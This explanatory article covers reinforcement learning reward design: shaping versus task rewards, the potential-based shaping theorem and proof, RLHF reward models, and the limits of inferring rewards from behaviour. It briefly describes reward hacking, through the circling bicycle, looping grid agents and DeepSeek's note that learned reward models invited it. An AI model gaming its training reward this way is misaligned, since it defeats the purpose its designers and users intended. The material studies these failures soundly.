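# Who decides which part of a reward counts as the real task

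## Task reward, helping signals and the people who tell them apart

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards instead of worked examples. The system, or agent, acts, receives a reward based on the result, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards later. Engineers have used the method to control robots, play board games and, more recently, train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

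The reward usually combines several signals. The *task reward* measures whether the agent did the job its designers had in mind. Other signals are added because the job is hard to learn without help. For example, a *shaping reward* is an extra reward meant to speed up learning without changing what the agent learns. People decide which signals count as the task and which as help. If they get this decision (the *designation*) wrong, the agent may learn to collect the helping rewards and neglect the job.

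### A robot and a charging dock

In this example, a robot starts on square 0 in a row of six squares, numbered 0 to 5, with a charging dock on square 5. Its *state* is the square it stands on. Its *actions* are to move one square left or right, and a move left from square 0 leaves it where it is. It receives a *reward* of 1 when it reaches the dock and 0 on every other step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin".

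The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one run, or episode. Designers often make later rewards count for less by using a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1. The reward on the first step counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, the policy "always go right" reaches the dock on the fifth step and earns 0.9⁴, about 0.66. A policy that turns back for one square takes seven steps and earns 0.9⁶, about 0.53. An *optimal policy* earns the highest expected return, which here requires going right from every square.

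If the dock is moved twenty squares away and every episode ends after twenty steps, a robot that tosses a coin at each step arrives only if the coin comes up "right" twenty times running, which happens about once in a million episodes (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Every other episode returns 0, whether the robot stopped a few squares short of the dock or never left the start, so these episodes give the learning algorithm no signal for improving the robot's behaviour. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out that rewards that match the task exactly are often this sparse, and that designers therefore tend to replace them with denser ones. The encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) says that more frequent feedback matters most at the beginning, because it leads the agent to try promising behaviour early.

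### One number without labels

A designer who adds such help usually writes the training signal as a weighted sum:

r = r_task + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Each h is an extra signal and each w is its weight. Suppose the robot gets 0.1 for every step towards the dock and loses 0.02 per step for battery use. On its last step it receives 1 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 1.08. The learning algorithm gets only the 1.08, and nothing in that number marks the 1 as the task and the 0.1 as encouragement. Suppose a second engineer thinks that saving battery is the real purpose and docking is a means to it, but writes down the same terms with the same weights. The two engineers' robots would train identically. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) write in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that rewards are "abstract signals whose source and meaning are irrelevant" to the theory and algorithms of reinforcement learning.

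Calling one part of the reward the real task therefore has an effect only through the choices people make about the sum. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a water reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, where an engineer might reward power output, penalize every step on which farmers go short of water, and set a large penalty for a flood. The engineer has to judge which signals to include, since people on the shore also care about boating and wildlife. The engineer also has to choose the mathematical form. A fixed penalty per flood is the same whether the water covers a meadow or a town, and some preferences can't be expressed as a weighted sum at all.

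The link between reward weights and outcomes may be far from linear, so doubling the reward for power may not double the power. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) stress in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* that small changes in the weights can also lead to very different behaviour after retraining, and they add that practitioners still mostly set weights by trial and error.

The robot's designer also chooses how long to keep the 0.1, and might remove it once the robot docks reliably or leave it in permanently. Finally, somebody picks the *task metric*, the measure people use to judge the finished system. It may differ from every signal used in training. The robot's task metric could be the share of mornings when it starts work with a full battery, which none of its rewards measures.

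### Should the reward state the task?

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write in the field's standard textbook that the reward should specify "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved" (2018 edition, quoted by Booth and colleagues). The usual example is chess. A program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them but lose the game, so the designer should reward only winning. A designer who knows something about good play can put that knowledge elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy.

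*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a small mathematical example of how badly an agent can do when it is rewarded for means as well as ends. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state, where the reward is 0 per step. To reach its goal, it has to pass through a middle state with a reward of −1. The goal gives a large reward, M, and the agent then returns to the ordinary state for another long wait. The best policy is to keep repeating this cycle. Suppose the designer gives a reward of M/20 in the middle state because it is a useful stepping stone. The agent can then stay there and collect M/20 at every step, which is more than the average it would get by going on to the goal and waiting again. Under the true reward, it loses 1 per step forever, the worst possible result in that world.

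Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixing of means and ends has this effect if M is large enough and the wait is long enough. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the agent can reach the rewarding states only rarely but can linger in useful states that give no reward.

Practice seldom follows the textbook rule. Booth and colleagues note that Sutton and Barto break it themselves by giving one of their example agents a bonus for trying actions it has neglected, which guides how the agent explores.

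Barto is also an author of the best-known case for the other view. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, keep the designer's standard apart from the reward that the agent receives. They call the standard a fitness function, F, by analogy with evolution, and it gives a score to the agent's whole history h. The agent learns from some reward function r, which need not resemble F. The optimal reward function is simply the one that makes this particular agent score best, on average, over the environments it may face:

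r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)], where h is the history of an agent that learned from r.

Nothing in this definition forbids paying the agent for a means.

Their main experiment puts an agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness goes up by one for each step on which the agent is not hungry. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. The team tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many of them did better than the obvious candidates, which depended on hunger alone. The best function penalized the agent 0.05 per step for being hungry and thirsty, but only 0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty. Every function that beat the best hunger-only reward included some penalty for thirst. Performance depended considerably on the size of that penalty and peaked at 0.04. Functions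 that made quenched thirst too rewarding kept the agent at the water when it should have been eating.

An agent can do better at a goal by pursuing a different one. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) attribute this gain to the agent's limitations. In one of their tests, a simulated bird hunts for worms at the ends of three corridors. It cannot see a worm until it stands on it, and it does not remember where it has looked. Rewarded only for eating, the bird caught 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than a bird that moved at random (0.0060). The best reward function found in their search raised the figure to 0.0745. It put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions the bird had not taken recently, so the helping signal had nearly seven times the weight of the task reward. A less limited agent, which remembered where it had looked, reached 0.1153.

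In another test, the benefit disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to find a worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal.

The two views disagree less than they seem to. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) distinguish between using reward to evaluate behaviour and using it to guide behaviour. Sutton and Barto's rule uses one signal for both, while Singh, Lewis and Barto use a separate signal for each. Their approach helps when the agent is limited and the designer can measure success. They had an exact fitness function and could test thousands of candidate rewards against it. Bratman and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a known objective.

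That is a strong assumption outside a grid world. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes the opposite, that people's preferences are complex and hard to specify, so the agent optimises a stand-in that only approximates them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) goes further and treats a written reward only as evidence of what its designer wants. The less a designer can rely on an outside measure, the stronger the case for the textbook's caution, because rewarding the means to a goal can then go wrong without anyone noticing.

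### Rewards for language models

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model on rewards derived from people's judgments. Researchers developed it for problems that are hard to specify, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. In the basic method, engineers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a scoring model to them, and finally use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score well.

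The scoring model is called the *reward model*. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual training data, in which an annotator sees a question with two candidate answers and picks one. Training fits scores to these choices, with the probability of preferring answer A to answer B given by 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Everything that influenced the annotators, whether accuracy, tone or length, is combined into a single score, with no record of which of these they regarded as the task.

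*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) trains a model by comparing the rewards its answers receive. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) credits the method to a 2024 paper, DeepSeekMath. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a reward. After a rescaling step, which matters when several rewards are added together, training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The rewards may come from a reward model or from fixed rules.

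The Chinese company DeepSeek at first used rule-based rewards to train its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward for the experimental version, R1-Zero, was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The format reward looks like a helping signal, since a rule can only check an answer it can find, but a wrong answer in the right format still earns some reward. The team kept learned reward models out of the reasoning training because it had found them open to *reward hacking*, which means raising the training reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that DeepSeek added learned preference rewards for the full R1 only in a later stage, once the model's reasoning was solid.

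### Who decides

In most of these examples an engineer makes the decision, often by default. Hayes and colleagues object that an engineer who sets the weights for a reservoir is guessing at the preferences of the people who ought to decide, such as a government, and at how each weight will affect the system's behaviour. Domain experts sometimes decide the part they know, as when wind farm operators use their experience to set the balance between power output and wear on the turbines.

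Users can also decide, if the system gives them a choice. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the signals separate and produces a set of policies with different trade-offs, from which the user picks one. But the scores alone can mislead users. Mone and colleagues built a treasure-hunting game in which policies with neighbouring scores send a submarine in opposite directions, and they note that one of those directions might take a real vessel into another country's waters.

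For language models, another model may decide which part of the reward counts as the real task. Lambert describes using language models as judges, including judges that work from a *rubric*, a list of criteria for the answer to a particular prompt. People may write the criteria, but the judge decides how well each answer meets them.

Part of the decision can be automated. Bratman and colleagues divided a fixed budget of computing time between an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which chooses the actor's reward function and can change it from step to step. In several small worlds and in the board game Othello, this did better than giving the whole budget to an actor that used the designer's own reward. The designer still had to write that reward, because the critic learned from it.

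## The bicycle that rode in circles and the theorem on safe shaping

In the late 1990s, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen taught a computer to ride a simulated bicycle. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the first stage, in which the agent only had to stay upright. At each time step, it received the angle of the bicycle's lean, how that angle was changing, and the position and speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. The only reward signal was a penalty for falling over. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. On average, the agents fell about 500 times before they could balance for 1,000 seconds.

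In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) then gave the agent the harder task of balancing while riding to a particular place. To help it find the way, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote, in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

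On each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer to a distant goal and then about 60 metres further away. The agent was rewarded for getting closer but not penalised for moving away, so circling raised its total reward. Nobody could detect the problem from that total, but anyone who looked at the bicycle's track could see it.

### A loop that pays and a loop that doesn't

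Klassen illustrates the problem with a small numerical example, without discounting. Three places, A, B and C, lie in a row, and one more step from C reaches the goal and earns 100. Every other step loses 1. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 to each of these other steps that moves towards the goal. A step from A to B now earns 3 − 1 = 2 and a step back earns −1, so each round trip gains 1. Going straight from A to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 100 = 104. An agent that moves back and forth between A and B exceeds that total after 105 round trips, and it can continue indefinitely.

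The remedy is to give each place a number, called its *potential*, and to add the change in potential to the agent's reward. Suppose A, B and C have potentials of 0, 3 and 6. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 3 on top of the step penalty.

| Reward scheme | A to B | B to A | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cost only | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Plus 3 for each step forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
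| Plus the change in potential | +2 | −4 | −2 |

The round trip now costs exactly what it cost before anyone added help, while a step in the right direction still pays at once.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. Let s be the current state, a the action and s' the next state. The designer chooses any potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds this shaping reward to the task reward R:

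F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Under the theorem, a policy is optimal for R + F if and only if it is optimal for R alone. This holds whether Φ is a good guide to the task, a poor one or nonsense.

The discount factor γ in front of Φ(s') lets the potentials along the route cancel when later rewards count for less. Take the robot from the previous section, which starts on square 0 and heads for a dock on square 5, with γ = 0.9. Give squares 0 to 4 potentials of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and give the dock a potential of 0. The robot's shaping rewards on the way to the dock are 0.09, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 and −0.4. After discounting, the first four add up to 0.26244 and the last is −0.26244. The shaping rewards therefore reward each of the first four steps but leave the robot's return at 0.66, the same as without them. A robot that turns back for one square also gets a net 0 from shaping, so its return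 stays at 0.53.

This happens on every path because each potential appears twice, added when the agent arrives in a state and subtracted when it leaves. Over a long run, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state, and the agent can't change where it started. Bahrpeyma's (2026) survey, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, clarifies that some steps around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total return by looping to collect those rewards.

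### The proof

The full proof takes a few lines of algebra, which Klassen sets out. Write Q*(s, a) for the highest expected return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q* in each state. These values satisfy the *Bellman equation*, which splits the return into the next reward and the best that can follow it:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ max Q*(s', a') ]

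E is the average over the states s' to which the action may lead, and the maximum is over the actions a' available there. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ max Q*(s', a') ] − Φ(s)

Next, add γΦ(s') inside the brackets and subtract it again, which changes nothing. The subtracted copy can go inside the maximum, because Φ(s') is the same whichever action a' the agent takes:

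Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s')) ]

The terms γΦ(s') − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. If Q̂(s, a) stands for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), the line becomes:

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + F(s, a, s') + γ max Q̂(s', a') ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped problem. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, it has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal values when the agent learns from R + F. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. On square 3, for example, moving right is worth 0.9 and moving left 0.729 without shaping. With shaping, both values are 0.3 lower, at 0.6 and 0.429.

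Klassen adds that the identity holds for every policy, not just the optimal one, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it. This is useful in practice because training seldom finds the exact optimum.

The proof also suggests how to choose a potential. If Φ(s) equals the best return available from s, the best return in the shaped problem is 0 everywhere, and the agent can find the right action from the next reward alone. A designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task, but a rough estimate may be enough. In one of the tests that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid to the opposite corner, receiving a reward of −1 per step, and its moves go as intended 80% of the time. Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps left as the number of squares to go divided by 0.8, and used minus that figure as the potential. Eight squares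 from the goal, the potential is −10. They also tried half that potential. In another version of the grid, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If a designer adds any other form of reward for moving between states, the optimal policy changes in at least one world, though the added reward may do no harm in others.

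In the bicycle example, suppose the designer gives a bonus of 1 instead of 3 for each step forward, with no matching deduction for steps back. If every step in either direction also carries a penalty of 1, a round trip of one step forward and one back totals −1, and the agent has no reason to loop. If the penalty were 0.4, the round trip would total 0.2, and the agent would circle again. The designer therefore needs to know the step penalty to be sure that a bonus of 1 is safe, whereas a potential-based reward is safe whatever the penalty is.

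The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If an extra reward is not a difference of potentials, there are two routes between the same two states that collect different amounts of it. Say one collects 3 and the other nothing. If the second route is truly better by 1, the extra reward makes the agent take the first. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares potential shaping to conservative fields in physics, where the work done in moving an object depends only on where it starts and ends, as with the height a walker gains on a hill.

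According to course notes also called *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had shown in 1975 that this form is safe, while the converse was new in 1999 and relied on an assumption about which transitions are possible. Jenner and colleagues later proved a similar converse under weaker assumptions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve optimal policies, which matters when a system has to infer the reward from people's behaviour.

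Bahrpeyma warns against taking the converse to mean that useful shaping must be potential-based. Researchers have found wider classes of safe rewards for problems with extra structure. Much of that work concerns bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states, which designers have long used despite knowing that the bonuses can change the optimal policy.

### Shaping as a first guess

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, estimates of the return from each action in each state, and correct an entry after every step. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two such learners. One starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping reward F. The other receives no shaping reward, but its table starts at Φ(s) for every action in state s.

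Suppose both take the same first step, from s to s', and receive a task reward r. The algorithm called Q-learning corrects an estimate in proportion to its error, which is the reward plus γ times the best estimate for the next state, minus the current estimate. For the shaped learner the error is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ × 0 − 0

and for the learner with the head start it is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

These corrections are equal, and Wiewiora shows by induction that they stay equal for as long as the two learners have the same experiences. Their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most common ways of choosing an action depend only on the differences between actions, so the two learners behave identically. Wiewiora concludes that for a task with a manageable list of states, a designer might as well fill in the table at the start and leave the reward alone.

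This makes the theorem easier to believe. The potential is a first guess at how good each state is, and experience gradually corrects the guess. It also shows how a bad potential can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results for tasks in which the agent must reach a goal as fast as possible. If the starting values are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, the search time stays polynomial. Both learners would eventually reach the same optimal policy, but the one with low starting values might not reach it in the training time an engineer has.

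Bahrpeyma notes that the equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks or to every learning rule. A network has no separate table entry for each state, so a designer can't write Φ directly into it, and shaping rewards may still be useful there.

### Where the episode ends

The cancellation needs every potential that the agent collects to be taken back at the next step. If an episode stops, there is no next step. After H steps the return has changed by

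γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

where s_H is the last state. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* makes the consequence explicit: the last state depends on the policy, so *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) treats the shaped return and the original return as two different objectives.

Suppose the robot's designer gives the dock a potential of 0 but forgets that a fall down a nearby stairwell also ends the episode. The stairwell has a potential of 2 because it is close to the dock. The task reward is 1 for docking and 0 for falling, but without discounting, the total shaping reward is 2 higher for falling than for docking, so the robot learns to fall down the stairs.

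The usual solution, from Grześ (2017), is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode can end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that each step removes the potential added by the step before, and a final potential of zero leaves nothing to remove.

Setting the last state's potential to zero guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can slow learning. Engineers often cut training episodes short to give the agent varied experience. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, if the last state always has a potential of zero, an episode that stopped just short of the goal has the same return as one that went nowhere. The paper's method therefore leaves the final potentials as they are, which speeds up learning but gives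 up the guarantee.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if the shaping reward uses the potential as it stood when the agent reached each state:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s') − Φₜ(s)

The amount added to the reward when the agent enters a state and the amount subtracted when it leaves must come from the same version of Φ. Suppose the agent enters B when B's potential is 3, and the designer raises it to 5 before the agent leaves. If the system then subtracts 5, the two amounts no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma points out that this can easily happen in systems that store experiences and learn from them again, if they update only one half of the formula.

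In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) train simulated robot arms with a changing potential. They show pairs of images to a small AI model that interprets images and text, and ask it which image is closer to a goal described in words. They then fit a scoring model to the answers, much as engineers fit a reward model in RLHF, and turn its scores into potentials between 0 and 0.9. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode at a potential of 0, so the total reward for that last step is always positive.

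Their method builds on an earlier one, RL-VLM-F, which used a similar score as the reward itself, so a mistaken judgment about two images could change what the robot learned to do. When the score is used as a potential, the same mistake should only slow the robot's learning, so Müller and Kudenko can use cheaper, less accurate models. Both methods get their labels from the same kind of source, but Müller and Kudenko designate the reward of 1 for reaching the goal as the task and the score as help.

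They also recalculate the stored shaping rewards whenever the potential changes. Bahrpeyma describes such learners as solving a series of slightly different problems, each safe by the original theorem. The theorem does not cover how well a neural network handles these changes.

### Advice in any form

Most people don't think in potentials. An expert may want to tell an agent "go right" or "push the cart the way the pole is leaning". In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed *dynamic potential-based advice*, which was meant to accept any such advice as a reward without changing the optimal policy. The system learns a potential for each state-action pair, adjusting it until the shaping reward F matches the reward the expert would have given.

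One reason to doubt this is that if any reward could become harmless once the system had learned to write it as a difference of potentials, the bicycle's bonus for progress would be harmless too.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the mistake in the 2015 proof. When a potential depends on the action as well as the state, shaping no longer lowers all the values in a state by the same amount, so the agent has to add the potential back before it compares actions. The 2015 proof added back the starting potential, Φ₀, and since that was zero, the agent seemed to need no correction. But Φ₀ is right only for the agent's first action. After that, the agent has to add back the current potential, Φₜ.

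They tested this on a grid of four squares, with an expert who gave the agent a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. The original method never settled on the shortest route, even when the agent explored more, but the corrected method did. With a good expert, though, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential of an advised action keeps falling during training, so the latest value takes away more than the earlier shaping rewards had added, which discourages the moves the expert recommends.

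Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), which does not change the reward. The agent learns one set of values from the task and another from the advice. It combines the two to choose actions, with a weight on the advice that falls linearly from 1 to 0 over C episodes, so the task reward alone determines the final policy. PIES found the shortest route despite the bad expert, and with good advice it learned faster than the unaided agent on a 20-by-20 grid and in a pole-balancing task.

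The experimenters still had to decide how long to use the expert's advice. On the small grid, the best value of C they tried was 5 with the bad expert and 50 with the good one. Someone who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose between these values in advance. A poor choice slows training but does not change the final policy if training continues long enough after the advice ends.

### A running humanoid

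Grid worlds are small enough for an agent to find the optimum. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tried potential-based shaping on a problem closer to engineering practice, a simulation of a humanoid robot built at MIT. A neural network controlled ten leg joints and had to make the robot run and turn at specified speeds.

The baseline reward gave points for matching those speeds and penalized things such as jerky movements, high torque and falls. The team added three helping signals, which rewarded the robot for keeping its body upright, holding it near a height of 0.6 metres, and keeping its leg joints straight and symmetrical. They trained the robot ten times with the baseline alone, ten times with the helping signals added as ordinary rewards, and ten times with the same signals added as potentials.

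Potential-based shaping barely sped up learning, but its final scores varied less from run to run, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for ordinary shaping and 2.025 for the baseline alone. The clearest benefit appeared when the team multiplied the weight of one helping signal at a time by factors from 0.1 to 10. With large weights, ordinary shaping made the robot pursue the helping signal at the expense of running. Rewarding an upright body was especially harmful because a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. The same weight changes had much less effect with potential-based shaping.

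Ordinary shaping turned a designer's guess about the robot's height into a requirement. The designers had picked 0.6 metres by hand, and with ordinary shaping the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres. With potentials, it ran at 0.639 metres and scored slightly higher on the baseline reward.

The experiment only approximates the theorem's conditions. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting the potential made training unstable, so they used a shaping reward of Φ(s') − Φ(s), although the learning algorithm used a discount factor of 0.99. With the correct formula, a robot that holds a perfect posture with a potential of 1 loses 0.01 at every step. Without the discount it loses nothing, but the policy guarantee no longer strictly holds. Dropping the discount adds an ordinary reward of 0.01 × Φ(s') per step. This is small compared with the weights of 1 to 5 in the ordinary version,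 which may explain why the potentials still interfered so little.

The team also watched the robots run. Those trained on the baseline reward alone ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns, yet they scored slightly higher on that reward than robots trained with ordinary shaping. Both forms of shaping corrected the gait. The inward stance probably helped the robots avoid falling early in training and then persisted. If it had been optimal under the baseline reward, potential-based shaping could not have removed it in the long run.

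### When the label is wrong

The theorem takes as given which part of the reward is the real task. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for a parcel and loses 1 per step. A rough route takes two steps and a gentle one takes four. The designer sees gentle handling as a useful habit for the robot to learn, and so treats rewarding it as a helping signal. The customers, who have ordered glassware, would value gentle handling at 5.

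The designer has read Ng and colleagues and gives the gentle road a potential of 5, with 0 at the depot and on delivery. The robot receives 5 when it turns onto the gentle road and loses 5 when it hands over the parcel. The gentle route earns 10 − 4 + 5 − 5 = 6 and the rough route earns 10 − 2 = 8, so the trained robot takes the rough one. Raising the potential to 50 would make no difference, because the robot would receive 50 and then lose it.

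If the designer had given the 5 as an ordinary reward, the gentle route would earn 11 and the rough one 8. The same kind of extra reward sent the bicycle in circles, but here it would lead to the gentle deliveries customers want. Leaving the potential at 5 after a gentle delivery would have the same effect. That would break the theorem's requirement that the potential be zero at the end of an episode, and the designer would in effect have made gentleness part of the task.

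Potential-based shaping preserves the optimum of whatever reward the designer called the task, whether or not the designer was right. The bicycle's designers had chosen the right task, and a potential would have kept their bonus for progress from replacing it. Because the parcel robot's designer chose the wrong one, the same mathematics prevents the correct signal from influencing the final policy. The standard test of shaping would not reveal the mistake, because it evaluates the trained agent on the task reward alone. The rough route scores 8 on that test and the gentle route 6, so the designer would have to count the broken glasses to see the problem.

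## Learning the task from behaviour or feedback instead of naming it

The parcel robot's designer misjudged what the customers wanted. In *reward learning*, a program instead infers the reward from data about people, so no engineer has to write down the task. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses observations of someone doing a job to find a reward function that would explain their behaviour. Preference-based methods such as RLHF use people's comparisons of two pieces of behaviour. But many different reward functions usually fit the same data, and they can differ in which part of the behaviour they treat as the task.

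### The watchman at the gate

Suppose a watchman can be in a hut or at a gate. At each step he stays where he is or walks to the other place. An observer sees that he always walks to the gate and stays there, and wants to know what reward he is pursuing.

Under reward A, the guard gets 1 for each step he starts at the gate, so the task is standing guard. Reward B is reward A plus potential-based shaping. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 0 at the hut and 10 at the gate. The shaping reward is therefore 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 for walking to the gate, 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 for staying there and 0 − 10 = −10 for leaving.

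| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hut | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the gate | 0 | 9 |
| Stay at the gate | 1 | 0 |
| Walk back to the hut | 1 | −9 |

Reward B seems to describe a different job, in which the watchman earns 9 for arriving and nothing for standing guard, but his best plan is the same. From the hut, walking to the gate at once is worth 9 under either reward, and waiting one step first is worth 8.1. At the gate, staying is worth 10 under reward A and a trip to the hut is worth 9.1. Under reward B, the values are 0 and −0.9. So the observer can't tell from his behaviour whether guarding is the task and arriving a step towards it, or the other way round.

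The watchman's mistakes would not settle the question either. In a common model of imperfect behaviour, people favour better actions, and favour them more strongly the larger their advantage. The better action's advantage is 0.9 in both places under both rewards, so in the simplest version of the model he picks it 71% of the time in every case.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much about the reward each kind of data leaves undetermined, even when the data is unlimited. Noisy behaviour of this sort always leaves potential-based shaping undetermined. Perfect behaviour leaves more undetermined, because it shows which actions are best but not by how much. If reward A were a hundred times larger, a perfect watchman would act the same, but a noisy one would make almost no mistakes.

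### What comparisons add

Comparisons can distinguish the two rewards if the clips are short enough. Suppose a person compares one step of standing at the gate with an empty clip. Under the usual model of preferences, they choose the gate 73% of the time if they have reward A in mind and 50% if they have reward B. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of all possible clips, including very short ones, determine the reward for every step that can occur.

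Comparing whole episodes reveals less. Shaping changes an endless episode's return only by the potential of its starting state. If every episode starts in the hut, where the potential is 0, each episode has the same return under reward A as under reward B, so comparing episodes cannot distinguish the two rewards.

The result for short clips also requires people to make mistakes at exactly the rate the model assumes. We can infer from the 73% figure how much better one clip is, but an annotator who never errs gives us only the order. Suppose an agent can take an outcome worth 2 or gamble on an even chance of 3 or 0. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average, so the agent should decline. If the top prize were worth 5, the gamble would be worth 2.5 and the agent should accept. A person who ranks the three outcomes without error gives the same ranking in both cases.

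*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) shows that when a program tries to learn two reward components at once, the preference data it uses determine the pair but not which is which. With three or more components, infinitely many ways of dividing the total among them fit the data equally well. An outcome that scores 3, 0 and 0 on three components could just as well score 2, 2 and −1, provided that the scores of all other outcomes change by the same rotation. The data can't identify which component is the task, so a person still has to decide.

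### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues consider the ambiguity harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For a robot replacing the watchman at the same hut and gate, training on reward A or reward B produces the same optimal behaviour. Problems can arise when engineers reuse the reward elsewhere.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how shaping can become harmful. Suppose the hut also has a back door, which was locked while the observer watched, so trying it left the watchman inside and earned nothing. Later, someone locks the front door and opens the back one. If the program has stored reward B as "9 for going out of the front door", the robot can keep walking into the locked front door forever, earning 9 each time, while leaving by the back door earns it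 nothing.

Storing the reward as "9 for arriving at the gate" would avoid this, because it would still be a difference of potentials. But rewards that depend on where a step ends have their own weakness. Suppose a sticky lock opens on half of all attempts. A reward of 1 for opening and 0 for sticking averages 0.5, and so does a reward of −9 for opening and 10 for sticking, so behaviour that depends only on the average is the same under both. If a repair then makes the lock open 90% of the time, the averages become 0.9 and −7.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action whose odds have changed and any number, some reward that fits the old data gives the action that number as its new average.

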